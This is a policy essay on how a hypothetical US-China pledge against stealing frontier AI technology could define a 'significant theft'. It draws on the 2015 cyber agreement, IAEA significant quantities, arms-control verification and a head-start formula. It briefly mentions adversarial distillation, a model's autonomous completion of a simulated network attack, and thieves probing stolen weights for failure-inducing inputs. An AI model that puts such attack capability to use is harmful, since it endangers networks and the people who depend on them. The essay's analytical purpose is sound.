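# What counts as a significant theft of frontier AI technology

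## What a no-theft pledge would cover

A no-theft pledge is a state's commitment not to steal another country's AI technology or knowingly support anyone else who does. No government is known to have made one. The idea is worth working out because the most capable AI systems now matter to armies and intelligence services as well as businesses, and because the United States openly accuses China of taking American AI capability on a large scale.

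If two states exchanged such pledges, they would soon need to account for how widely thefts differ in their effects. Stealing a complete copy of the world's best model would break the pledge, and so would stealing an old file whose equal anyone can download for free, but the old file would give the thief little it didn't already have. A *significant theft* is a breach whose effects are large enough to defeat the pledge's purpose, though it is hard to say how large that is.

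### What an AI company has to lose

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that exists at a given date, whether or not its maker has released it. Making one takes compute, data and algorithms. Compute is calculating power, in practice many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Data is the text, code, images and other material the model learns from. Algorithms are the design of the model and the procedure that adjusts it during training.

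In the main stage of training, the model predicts the next fragment of a text. The training program compares the prediction with the actual text, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make similar predictions slightly better. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Later stages use smaller and more carefully chosen material, such as expert-written examples and ratings of competing answers, to turn the text predictor into a useful tool.

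Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, sorted AI trade secrets into models and the algorithms, data and hardware used to make them. Helen Toner leads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. A pledge needs a slightly finer division, into five kinds of asset, because a company's old models are worth less than its new ones and a rival can learn a good deal from a model without copying it.

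Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Toner estimates that the file for a leading model is probably several terabytes, small enough to fit on one large hard drive. Stealing it from a company's systems is hard but possible. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run, alter and build on the model without the expert team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it. Frontier companies generally treat the weights as the first thing to protect.

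A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, either from one moment in its training or from an earlier version. Developers save many of them. A stolen checkpoint is the same sort of file as the finished model, but older or less complete. Some checkpoints are only a few days behind the best model in existence, while others are less capable than current open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

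Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods and know-how for building, training or running models. They include model designs, the sequence of steps in a training run, new research ideas, and small practical tricks. They are hard to guard, since a valuable one may fit in a single sentence in a company's internal chat. Toner points out that researchers who change jobs often carry them between companies and countries. A pledge against theft could hardly forbid that, and even in ordinary trade-secret law it is hard to distinguish what an engineer has learned from what they have taken.

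Training data ranges from text collections of many trillions of words, mostly scraped from the internet, to small sets of examples that specialists wrote by hand. The scraped text is the least secret, since another developer can scrape the same sites. The handwritten examples take money and expert time to produce, and some are held by outside suppliers whose security may be worse than the developer's.

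The last asset is the service the company sells, which lets customers send requests to a model through an interface and receive its outputs. Anyone can collect those outputs and train another model on them, a technique called distillation. Much of this is legitimate. Google distils its large Gemini models into the smaller and cheaper Gemini Flash series, and academics distil commercial models in their research. Distillation becomes adversarial when someone does it against the provider's terms to build a rival model. It lets them speed up or skip parts of development, mainly by supplying training data, but it cannot fully reproduce the original model.

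Whether adversarial distillation is theft is debatable. The American companies treat it as a breach of their terms of service, which makes it a contract matter, and the customer paid for the outputs. Toner says only that it could count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means. States drafting a pledge would have to specify in the text whether adversarial distillation counts, because the phrase "theft of AI technology" leaves this unclear.

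Toner's breakdown includes hardware, but it is not among the five. Chip designs are sensitive, and a pledge might well protect them. But a thief can do little with a stolen design without access to the most advanced chip factories, most of which belong to the Taiwanese company TSMC. A stolen design's value therefore depends mainly on who can manufacture it, which is a separate subject.

### The commitment of September 2015

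The nearest thing to a precedent is a promise about theft by hacking that the United States and China made to each other in September 2015, during Chinese President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. The White House published the outcome of the visit in its *FACT SHEET* (2015). Earlier that month, President Barack Obama had said that his administration saw alleged Chinese cyber theft of trade secrets as "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*.

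The US and Chinese governments each promised not to commit or knowingly support "cyber-enabled theft" of trade secrets, confidential business information and other intellectual property. The pledge applied to theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors" (fact sheet, quoted in Conventus Law, 2015). The two countries also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity, work on norms for how states behave online, and set up a high-level dialogue (Rennack and Theohary, *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*).

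Nearly all of the clause's limits come from its phrase about intent, which excludes spying for security purposes, as the American side intended. When Obama announced the deal, he said that the United States does not engage in cyber economic espionage "for commercial gain", which denied only that kind of spying. In 2015 the line between security and commercial spying was reasonably clear, since the plans for a fighter jet have a military use and the formula for a paint has a commercial one. With a frontier model, that line nearly disappears. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software, and held the model back from public release. An intelligence service that stole such a model could truthfully say it wanted the model for national security, and a week later a commercial firm could be using the same model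 to write code.

A pledge against "cyber-enabled" theft, like the one the United States and China made in 2015, would leave out some theft by insiders. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who had worked at Google, of economic espionage for taking large volumes of confidential material, much of it about the company's AI chips. An employee who copies files they can access for work has not obviously committed cyber-enabled theft, and one who simply remembers a training method has not committed it.

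The governments were responsible only for theft they committed themselves or knowingly supported. The pledge did not cover a private company that stole on its own, unless someone could show that officials knew and helped. A no-theft pledge for AI modeled on it would leave the same gap, which is large because private companies do most of the frontier development in both countries.

Finally, the 2015 text sets no minimum size for a theft, so stealing one customer list would breach it, as would stealing an entire product line. The dialogue that came with it did not set one either. Officials were to meet twice a year to review how promptly and how well each side answered the other's requests. They could raise complaints there, but had no agreed way to tell serious ones from trivial ones.

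### What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI

Theft was already a public grievance when the US and Chinese governments began talking about AI in 2026. In April, Semafor reported that a White House memo had accused China of "industrial-scale campaigns" to take the capabilities of American models. A few weeks later, President Donald Trump met Xi in Beijing. Afterwards, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent described a protocol on best practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", and China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recounts both statements. Bessent's remark is closer to the subject of theft than anything either government has since announced as agreed, but it concerned criminals and terrorists, not what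 the two states might take from each other.

Xi's visit to Washington from September 23 to 25 produced a formal list of results. According to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two sides agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House's description of this item, which is almost identical but uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The Chinese list is detailed enough to include two giant pandas for Zoo Atlanta, but no item on it concerns the theft of technology.

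Four days after the visit ended, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a domestic agreement that does not include China. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary deal between the president and six AI companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. At the same time, Trump was rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

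The November talks added some substance, but none of it was about theft. In a speech on November 10, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to the Reuters report *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urged both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in any major military action that uses AI, and that they had not discussed the spying allegations then surrounding the chip company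 Nvidia. China's foreign ministry calls those allegations groundless. The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

As of early December 2026, a no-theft pledge for AI is hypothetical, but at least one person has proposed something similar. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, has suggested that the two governments use their dialogue to define red lines on subjects including "model theft", AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity and military escalation.

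MacCarthy and Schonander, who quote the proposal, think it asks too much for now. They want officials and technical experts to share what they know about risks and how to reduce them, without either side making concessions in return for the other's restraint. Red lines might follow once some trust has returned. They have in mind understandings like the 2024 statement in which Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each side thought that restraint was wise for its own reasons and would have kept to it anyway.

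Their caution about timing seems right, but a no-theft pledge would have to be a bargain rather than an understanding of that sort. A state that stops stealing gives up something useful, and it has little reason to do so unless the other side gives up something too. The bargain would not necessarily be lopsided. Chinese developers have so far left less to steal by publishing the weights of most of their models, but *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed.

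### Why some losses have to count for more than others

Parties to a no-theft pledge need to know what would break it, which is hard to settle because attempts to steal from AI companies never stop. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. In the spring of 2026 hackers stole four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers. Anthropic attributed more than 24,000 accounts and 16 million interactions to distillation attempts by three Chinese firms. These cases, all from Toner's testimony, are only the ones that came to light. There may not have been a state behind any of them. But if even a small share of such incidents had official backing, a pledge that treated every loss equally would probably be broken at once.

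The injured state would then have two poor choices. It could end the agreement over the first small loss, and lose whatever restraint the pledge was producing on the losses that matter. Or it could let small losses pass without saying how small, so the other side would find out the limit only after crossing it.

A no-theft pledge should ban every theft and use the significance threshold only to decide when the injured state may treat the pledge as void. If the pledge banned only significant thefts, a thief could learn from the published threshold how much it could safely take. Under a total ban, the injured state could respond to any theft with protest, prosecution or expulsions. The theft of an obsolete checkpoint, for example, would still bring a protest, but it would not release the victim from its own promise. Arms control has a similar standard, effective verification, which requires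 inspectors to catch militarily significant cheating in time to respond but tolerates some chance of missing lesser violations.

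## What makes a loss significant

Three obvious tests could set the threshold for leaving the pledge. Under an *item test*, a theft is significant if the thief took at least the listed amount of something on an agreed list. Under a *gain test*, it is significant if it lets the thief do something it otherwise could not have done, or could have done only much later, and the gain exceeds an agreed margin. Under a *harm test*, it is significant if it causes, or makes likely, more than an agreed level of damage to the victim or the public.

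The three tests often lead to the same conclusion. If a state steals the best model in the world, runs it on its own chips and uses it to break into the victim's power grid, the theft is significant by all three. In less clear-cut cases, the tests lead to different conclusions. If negotiators had agreed only on the word "significant", each side would favour whichever test suited it after a theft.

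The tests also require different evidence. To apply an item test, the victim needs to know what the thief took. A gain test requires some idea of what the thief could already do, which the thief will usually keep secret. For a harm test, the victim may have to wait to see what harm the theft causes.

### Illegal, deliberate and material

The significance of a theft depends on the size of its effects, not on whether it was illegal. Linwei Ding committed a crime by copying Google's files, regardless of how much those files added to anyone's capability. Adversarial distillation may be only a breach of contract, but it could still transfer a lot of capability.

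The significance of a loss also doesn't depend on what the thief intended. A spy who tries to steal the best model in the world but gets only a worthless file has achieved almost nothing. An intelligence service that copies a company's server to get emails, and later finds model weights among the files, has gained the model without planning to. The spy's attempt still warrants a protest, because it is evidence of what the state behind it will try next.

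*Material breach* is the hardest term to keep distinct. It comes from article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out the general rules for treaties. If one party to a two-party treaty commits a material breach, the other may invoke it to end or suspend the treaty. A party commits a material breach if it repudiates the treaty or violates a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose of the treaty".

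That definition depends on how important the violated provision is, not on how serious the violation is. In a long arms treaty, this excludes many minor violations, since a late notification usually breaks only a procedural clause. But a no-theft pledge has essentially one provision, so any theft violates it. Read literally, article 60 would let the victim withdraw from the pledge over a stolen copy of an obsolete checkpoint, which a significance threshold is supposed to prevent.

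Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets the parties write their own rules about breach. A pledge in treaty form should therefore state that only a significant theft gives the victim a right to terminate it. The Convention would not govern a purely political promise, which either side could drop at any time. The threshold for such a promise would be a shared expectation about when dropping it was reasonable.

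### Counting what the thief took

Nuclear inspectors have used an item test for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert material from civilian nuclear plants to weapons, so it needs to know how much missing material is cause for concern. It calls this amount a *significant quantity* and sets it at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium counts as highly enriched when at least 20% of it is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Uranium below 20% would need more enrichment before it could be used in a bomb, so the IAEA sets a higher figure for it, 75 kilograms of uranium-235.

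The IAEA defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount at which nobody can rule out that a state could make a bomb from it, allowing for the material a bomb-maker would lose in processing. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) explains that these amounts are therefore not the minimum for a bomb, though people often describe them that way. The agency uses them mainly for planning, and its inspectors aim to visit often enough that nobody could divert a significant quantity between visits.

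Cochran and Paine (1995) trace the origin of the figures in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, a critical study for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. A panel of expert advisers recommended the figures to the IAEA, which cites a 1967 United Nations document as its source. They apply to a country without nuclear weapons that is building its first one. The 8 kilograms was therefore originally based on what a state would gain from the plutonium, namely its first bomb. Because the experts had already made that judgment, inspectors have since only had to weigh the material.

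Cochran and Paine thought the significant quantities were far too high and proposed cutting them about eightfold, to 1 kilogram of plutonium and 3 kilograms of uranium-235. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki used 6.1 kilograms of plutonium and exploded with the force of 20,000 tons of TNT. They estimated that the same design with 3 kilograms would still have produced about 1,000 tons. In 1951 the United States tested a device with 1 to 2 kilograms of plutonium, and it also yielded roughly 1,000 tons.

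Besides the physics of small bombs, they argued that the IAEA should assume a skilled adversary, because enough about bomb design was public by then. They also wanted the threshold set well below the amount needed for one bomb, because a state could collect material from several places at once.

Their example is a plant that makes plutonium fuel. About 15 kilograms of plutonium sticks in the machinery each year, and the operator can measure this only to within 10%. After five years, 75 kilograms have built up, with an uncertainty of 7.5 kilograms. The IAEA becomes seriously concerned only at that point, as the uncertainty approaches its 8-kilogram threshold. If the threshold were 1 kilogram, the IAEA would have to stop the plant and clean it out within the first year.

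Thirty years later the figures are unchanged. Moore attributes this mostly to money, since halving the plutonium figure would mean inspecting about twice as often and the agency is chronically short of funds. Any revision also becomes a political fight among its members. The US Department of Energy makes different assumptions about the thief and uses 4 kilograms. If states put a list of protected AI items into a pledge, that list is likewise likely to remain in place long after the reasons for it have gone.

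An old threshold is tolerable for plutonium because the material hardly changes. The main isotope in weapon-grade plutonium has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so 8 kilograms stolen in 1967 would still be enough for a bomb today. But an AI model that was the best in the world when it was stolen may soon be no better than one anyone can download for free. A fixed list of AI items would therefore include more and more thefts that no longer matter.

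Quantity is also a poor measure of how significant a theft of AI technology is. Two thefts of 4 kilograms of plutonium add up to one significant quantity, but a thief who steals the same model twice gains nothing the second time, because the first file could have been copied. Stealing half of a weights file does not give the thief half of the model's capabilities. File size is a poor guide to value because a small new model can outperform a large old one, and the training computation thresholds in some laws have a related weakness. Algorithmic secrets have no useful measure of quantity.

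Finally, a theft of plutonium leaves the owner with less of it, which is why bookkeeping works as a safeguard. The owner of a copied model still has the whole model, and the thief can pass on further copies while keeping its own. An item test for AI would have to cover kinds of things, such as "the weights of a frontier model", and someone would have to review regularly which models still belonged on the list.

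### What the thief gains

American officials used a standard called effective verification to decide which Soviet treaty violations mattered. Under this standard, a violation matters because of what the violator gains from it. The best-known wording came from Paul Nitze, who negotiated and advised on nuclear arms for President Ronald Reagan. *Senate Executive Report 111-6*, the U.S. Senate's 2010 report on the New START treaty with Russia, quotes it. If the other side went beyond a treaty's limits "in any militarily significant way", the United States should be able to detect this in time to respond and "deny the other side the benefit of the violation".

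In the 1970s officials had spoken of "adequate" verification, which also meant catching militarily significant violations in time. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), Reagan's officials wanted to catch smaller violations too, and to answer those politically. They thought the Soviet Union might break provisions even where it gained no military advantage, and that the United States would suffer politically if Moscow seemed to violate treaties at will. In practice, the two standards were much the same when officials defended a treaty before the Senate. But a pledge that combined a total ban with a significance threshold would need to sort violations by the kind of response they deserve.

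Nitze applied the standard in a speech on December 15, 1987, a week after Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which banned a whole class of intermediate-range missiles. The CIA's declassified *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988) contains the text. Nitze admitted that inspectors could not rule out hidden Soviet missiles. But the Soviets could not test such missiles, train troops to use them or maintain bases for them without the Americans noticing. Without testing, training and bases, Nitze argued, a few hidden missiles were not a militarily significant capability.

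The argument partly applies to AI. A stolen model is also useless without support, mainly chips, electricity and engineers. Some thieves lack these and would find the model hard to use. But a state that already runs large data centres has all of them, and can switch some of its machines to the stolen model without building anything new.

In 2010 Defense Secretary Robert Gates used the standard differently. He told the Senate that Russia could not achieve "militarily significant cheating" under New START, partly because inspectors would probably notice. Extra Russian warheads would also have "little or no effect" on the American ability to retaliate, because submarines at sea and bombers on alert would survive an attack however many warheads Russia had. And the United States could respond by loading more warheads onto its own missiles.

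On this reasoning, the same violation can be serious or trivial depending on what the victim has. The U.S. Senate committee similarly observed that Russian cheating might matter more as both arsenals shrank. With a stolen model, the significance depends on what the thief already has. The same model might transform one country's capabilities but add little to another's. The gain is the difference between what the thief can do with the stolen item and what it could have done without the theft. One way to express this gain is how many months sooner the thief acquires a capability.

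The half of Nitze's standard that concerns the victim's ability to respond is much weaker here. If Russia had added warheads, the United States could have added its own, but nobody can take back a copied model. The victim might develop a better model, or repair software flaws that the stolen one could find before the thief exploits them, but either response would only reduce the thief's benefit. A pledge that borrows this standard should probably set a lower threshold for significance than an arms treaty would, because less of the gain can be undone.

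A gain test does have an advantage in deterrence. The Senate committee noted that Nitze's definition leaves deterrence out, and suggested looking at a violation as the would-be violator would, comparing what it stands to gain with what it risks. A state deciding whether to steal a model makes the same comparison. If the pledge collapses once the gain passes a certain point, the largest penalty applies to the most tempting thefts.

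The estimate is hard to make. In early February 1988 the *New York City Tribune* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had asked the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency to lower an estimate of the Soviet force of SS-20 missiles. The article is in the same CIA file as Nitze's speech. The sources may have been wrong, but the reported dispute was over a count of missiles, which are large physical objects. It is much harder to estimate how good a secret foreign model would have been by next summer without the theft, and whoever made that estimate would face at least as much pressure.

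### Damage to the victim or the public

American law already uses the phrase "significant theft". The *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (U.S. Congress, 2023) requires the president to identify, and normally to sanction, foreign persons who have knowingly engaged in or benefited from "significant theft of trade secrets" belonging to Americans. The theft must also be "reasonably likely to result in", or have "materially contributed to", a "significant threat" to the country's national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability.

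This is a harm test, but a likely threat is enough to meet it. It is also very loose. The act applies the word "significant" to both the theft and the threat but does not define it, though it defines words as ordinary as "person" and "entity". "Knowingly" includes people who should have known. The president decides who meets the test and can waive the sanctions in the national interest.

The government first used the act on February 24, 2026, more than three years after it became law. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) describes how Peter Williams, a former general manager at a US defense contractor, stole eight components of hacking tools that were for sale only to the US government and selected allies. Williams sold them for cryptocurrency to a Russian broker, which the Treasury identified as the St Petersburg company Operation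 Zero. The State Department sanctioned the company, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk, and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates on the day a court sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison.

The theft involved only eight components, which suggests that officials cared less about how much Williams took than about who might use it. They also targeted a buyer and reseller, and the buyer is often the one who makes a theft dangerous. But the case does little to clarify when a theft becomes significant. The law firm Steptoe considers the meaning of "significant threat" an open question, and expects the government could read it broadly enough to include AI.

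This kind of arrangement works for one country's sanctions because the same government judges the theft and chooses the punishment. Two rivals could not share it, because each would find that the other's thefts posed significant threats and that its own did not. The act also exempts authorized US intelligence activities, which a mutual pledge could not do.

California has a much narrower harm test. Its AI safety law, *California SB 53* (2025), requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. According to Mayer Brown (2025), these include unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or removal, but only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service stole a developer's best model, the developer would not have to report the theft as this kind of incident unless someone was killed or injured as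 a result.

Developers must disclose a critical safety incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. On a plain reading, this rule does not cover a theft that has not yet hurt anyone, because such a theft is not a critical safety incident. The restriction looks intentional, since a bill analysis from the California Legislature lists an amendment that narrowed some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm".

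The version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to report the theft of a frontier model's weights if the theft gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. California's law instead requires a report once a theft has caused injury. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to rework it, and the amendments moved it towards California's model. New York's original wording is still the better guide for a pledge, because a state that learns of a stolen model only after people have died has learned too late to act on the theft.

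Neither state wrote its rules to address espionage. SB 53 is a public safety law, and it leaves out losses that a pledge would have to consider. According to a California Assembly analysis, a fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage in deciding whether a risk is catastrophic. That exclusion makes sense for a safety law, but a country that had lost its lead in AI would still consider itself harmed.

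SB 53 also contains a small part of a gain test. The law does not treat information from a frontier model as a catastrophic risk if the public can already get much the same information from a source other than a frontier model. The reasoning is that harm should count against a model only if the model made a difference. A harm test for stolen AI needs the same exception, or it will count attacks that the thief could have carried out without the theft.

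### Four awkward thefts

The differences between the tests are easiest to see in unusual thefts. In each case below, the thief copies the complete weights of a frontier model. The last two columns show two versions of the harm test: the one California enacted, which requires that injury has already happened, and one that requires only likely damage.

| Theft | Item test | Gain test | Harm test: injury has happened | Harm test: damage is likely |
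|---|---|---|---|---|
| The thief never uses the model | Significant | Significant if the thief could run it | Not significant | Probably significant |
| The owner publishes the weights a week later | Significant | Usually minor | Not significant, unless someone is hurt that week | Usually minor |
| The thief is a state already ahead | Significant | Minor | Not significant | Depends on how the victim uses the model |
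| The thief is a gang without chips | Significant | Minor until someone else gets the file | Not significant | Probably significant |

A gain test should measure what the thief *can* do, not only what it has done. Suppose an intelligence service copies the model and leaves it on a disk. It seems wrong to count this as no gain, since the service could start using the model whenever it liked and the victim cannot know that it never will. Nitze treated the hidden missiles in the same way. He considered them insignificant because the Soviets could not make them usable in secret, and a Soviet promise to leave them alone would not have been enough.

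The item test clearly fails when the stolen model is one that its owner publishes a week later. The thief took the most valuable item on the list but gained only seven days. That would usually not matter, though it could if the model is good at finding software flaws and the owner had planned to spend the week warning the people who could fix them. The significance of the theft also depends on what the owner does next, because cancelling the release in response would make the thief's gain last much longer. The fair approach is to judge the theft by the owner's plans at the time, which the owner would have to be able to prove.

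Theft of a model can harm the victim even when the thief is a state that already has better AI. With the weights, the thief can search for inputs that make the model fail. If the victim's army or police rely on that model, the thief could use those inputs against them. This is an intelligence gain, like learning the weak points in a tank's armor. A gain test that counts only improvements in the thief's AI capability would miss it and rate the theft as minor.

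The gang cannot use the file on its own machines. It might rent computing power, or threaten to publish the weights unless the owner pays. More likely, it would look for a buyer such as Operation Zero, whose business was buying and reselling stolen tools. The test must therefore consider what whoever is likely to end up with the file could do with it, because the gang's own gain understates the danger. Even then, the theft would breach the pledge only if a state had knowingly supported the gang.

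The item test gives the same answer in all four cases, so it cannot separate significant thefts from lesser ones. But it is the only test that two hostile governments could apply quickly without trusting each other's intelligence. The harm test gives an answer too late to be useful if it requires injury, and if a threat is enough, each government can find one whenever it wants to. The gain test misses the state that steals to learn a rival's weaknesses, and it requires guessing what would have happened without the theft.

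Of the three, gain best fits the pledge's purpose, which is to stop theft from changing who holds which AI capabilities. Having to guess the gain is a serious drawback, but the IAEA's experience suggests a way to manage it. Experts can estimate in advance what each kind of item would be worth to a capable thief, and the parties can turn those estimates into a list that officials apply without redoing the analysis after every theft. An AI list would need revising far more often than once in half a century.

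## How much a theft adds to the thief's capability

A gain test measures *uplift*, which is how much more the thief can do with the stolen item than it could have done without it. The case without the item is a counterfactual, a situation that did not happen.

Uplift measured in months is the thief's *head start*. Uplift could also be measured as a difference in test scores, but months are easier to judge. Few negotiators could say whether ten more points on a hacking test should end an agreement between two states.

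### Measuring the head start

Without stealing anything, the thief could get a model as good as the best one the victim had on the day of the theft. It could build one, which would take L_own months, or wait for someone else to publish the weights of one, which would take L_open months. It would use whichever came sooner, so its wait is the smaller of the two, min(L_own, L_open).

The stolen item may not be the victim's best. Suppose it is only as good as the victim's best model was *a* months ago. The thief would have reached that lower level sooner on its own, so *a* comes off the total. The thief also needs time to put the file to use, because its engineers have to write or adapt the software that runs the model and get it working on their machines. If that takes *d* months, the head start H is:

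H = min(L_own, L_open) − a − d

Suppose a thief is nine months from matching the victim's best model on its own, but an open-weight model will match it in six. The stolen model is two months behind the victim's best and takes one month to set up. The thief would have it running one month after the theft, and could otherwise have used an equally capable open-weight model after four months, so its head start is 6 − 2 − 1 = 3 months. If the stolen model were six months behind, the result would be −1. The thief would do better to wait for the open-weight model, so its head start would be zero.

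Being nine months behind did not affect the result, because a thief twenty months behind would also have waited for the open-weight model. But if the thief could have matched the victim in five months, its head start would fall to two months. A state that is already ahead of the victim gains nothing from the theft.

Waiting also has advantages, because the compute needed for a given result keeps falling. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, reports that from 2012 to 2023 better methods halved the compute language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer who waits three months needs almost a quarter less compute.

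The term *d* should count only the extra time that the stolen file needs, since an open-weight model also takes some setting up, though it usually comes with instructions. The victim's best model may also be unreleased. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that AI companies have internal models more powerful than their public ones. A thief who takes the model behind a public service may therefore get something that already trails the company's best, and a comparison of public models would understate what a thief gains from an unreleased one.

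### One scale and a steady pace

The formula measures a model's lead as a single number of months, but a model can be far ahead at one task and barely ahead at another. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes how far Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic held back in April, stood out at hacking. Anthropic had not trained it for hacking, and the skill came from better reasoning about code and greater autonomy. On ExploitBench, a test of how well models attack software flaws, it scored 57.2, while Anthropic's best public model at the time scored 38.1. Someone who stole Mythos Preview might have gained many months in hacking but hardly any in translation.

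The parties could deal with this by calculating a separate head start for each capability they care about and using the largest. That would require good tests, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. When two models score near the top of a test, the results don't show the gap between them, so the calculated head start is too small.

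Subtracting *a* also assumes that others need one month to repeat one month of the victim's progress. If the victim has been improving its models twice as fast as the open-weight developers, a model two months behind the victim's best is four months behind at those developers' pace, and the head start in the example shrinks to 6 − 4 − 1, or one month. The victim's speed also makes L_own and L_open longer, because its newest model is further ahead of everyone else's. A fast-moving company's newest models are therefore especially valuable to steal, but they lose that value especially quickly as they age.

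### Chips and engineers

Measuring the thief's head start in months leaves out how much it can do in that time. A stolen model contains the results of the compute, data and algorithms used to build it, but the thief has to supply the compute to run it. Chips and engineers are *complements* to a stolen model, meaning the model is worth more to a thief who has more of them.

A running model's weights have to be held in the chips' memory. Even an advanced chip holds only a fraction of a terabyte, so a model of several terabytes needs a group of linked chips to run at all. One group can answer many requests, but a thief that wants to search the code of thousands of products for flaws, or read every message its spies intercept, needs data centres.

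The formula gives the same three months to a state that has 100,000 suitable chips and a criminal gang that rents 100, since neither could have built the model soon and both would have waited six months for an open-weight one. But in those three months, the state can do about a thousand times as much work with the stolen model. Wildeford makes a similar point about AI companies, which get far more out of the same model than ordinary users do because they run it with more compute, 10,000 times as much by Wildeford's rough guess.

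Without the theft, the state's data centres would have run the best model otherwise available, so the uplift is only the improvement in their work. But a small improvement across 100,000 chips can still matter more than a large one across 100.

A shortage of engineers reduces the head start by increasing *d*. If the gang took four months to get the model running instead of one, its head start would be 6 − 2 − 4 = 0 months. A shortage of chips hardly changes the result, because the formula treats the thief as having the capability once a single copy works.

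A gang's use of a stolen model still matters when a few successes are enough to do serious damage. Mosk cites a test in which the UK AI Security Institute had Mythos Preview attack a simulated corporate network. The model completed all 32 steps of the attack, from first reconnaissance to full control, in three out of ten attempts. No one was defending the network, so a real one would be harder to attack. But a gang that wants to hold one hospital to ransom needs only one attempt to succeed. Similarly, one correct set of instructions from a model might be enough to help someone make a biological weapon.

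For most uses, a test of significance should give the thief's head start more weight the more computing power the thief has to exploit it. A few capabilities are dangerous even when used on a small scale, and for those the head start should count in full even if the thief has hardly any chips.

### When the stolen model does research

In the worked example, a thief that only runs the stolen model loses its advantage four months after the theft, when open-weight models catch up. A thief with its own developers can keep improving the model. If they improve it as fast as open-weight developers improve theirs, the thief stays three months ahead of where it would have been without the theft.

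If the stolen model also speeds up the thief's research, the lead grows. For example, if the thief makes 25% more progress each month, the three-month lead increases to four and a half months after six months of work. The lead compounds because the better model helps build the next one.

The best evidence on how much current models help with AI research comes from Anthropic. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company proposed that developers publish how much of this work AI does. It estimated that its model Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means the model does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise.

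According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from internal records, mostly from July, and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude then examined how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate grader, also built on Claude, rated how much of each the AI did. The grader rated none of the work as fully autonomous, but it rated the AI as at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it. A model may misjudge its own contribution. The 26% of work that Claude led also doesn't translate directly into speed, since it could consist mostly of tasks that were never holding anyone up.

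METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the speed directly. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks of work at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the staffing at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed around 15 employees and examined internal data on test results, training compute, staffing and the use of AI.

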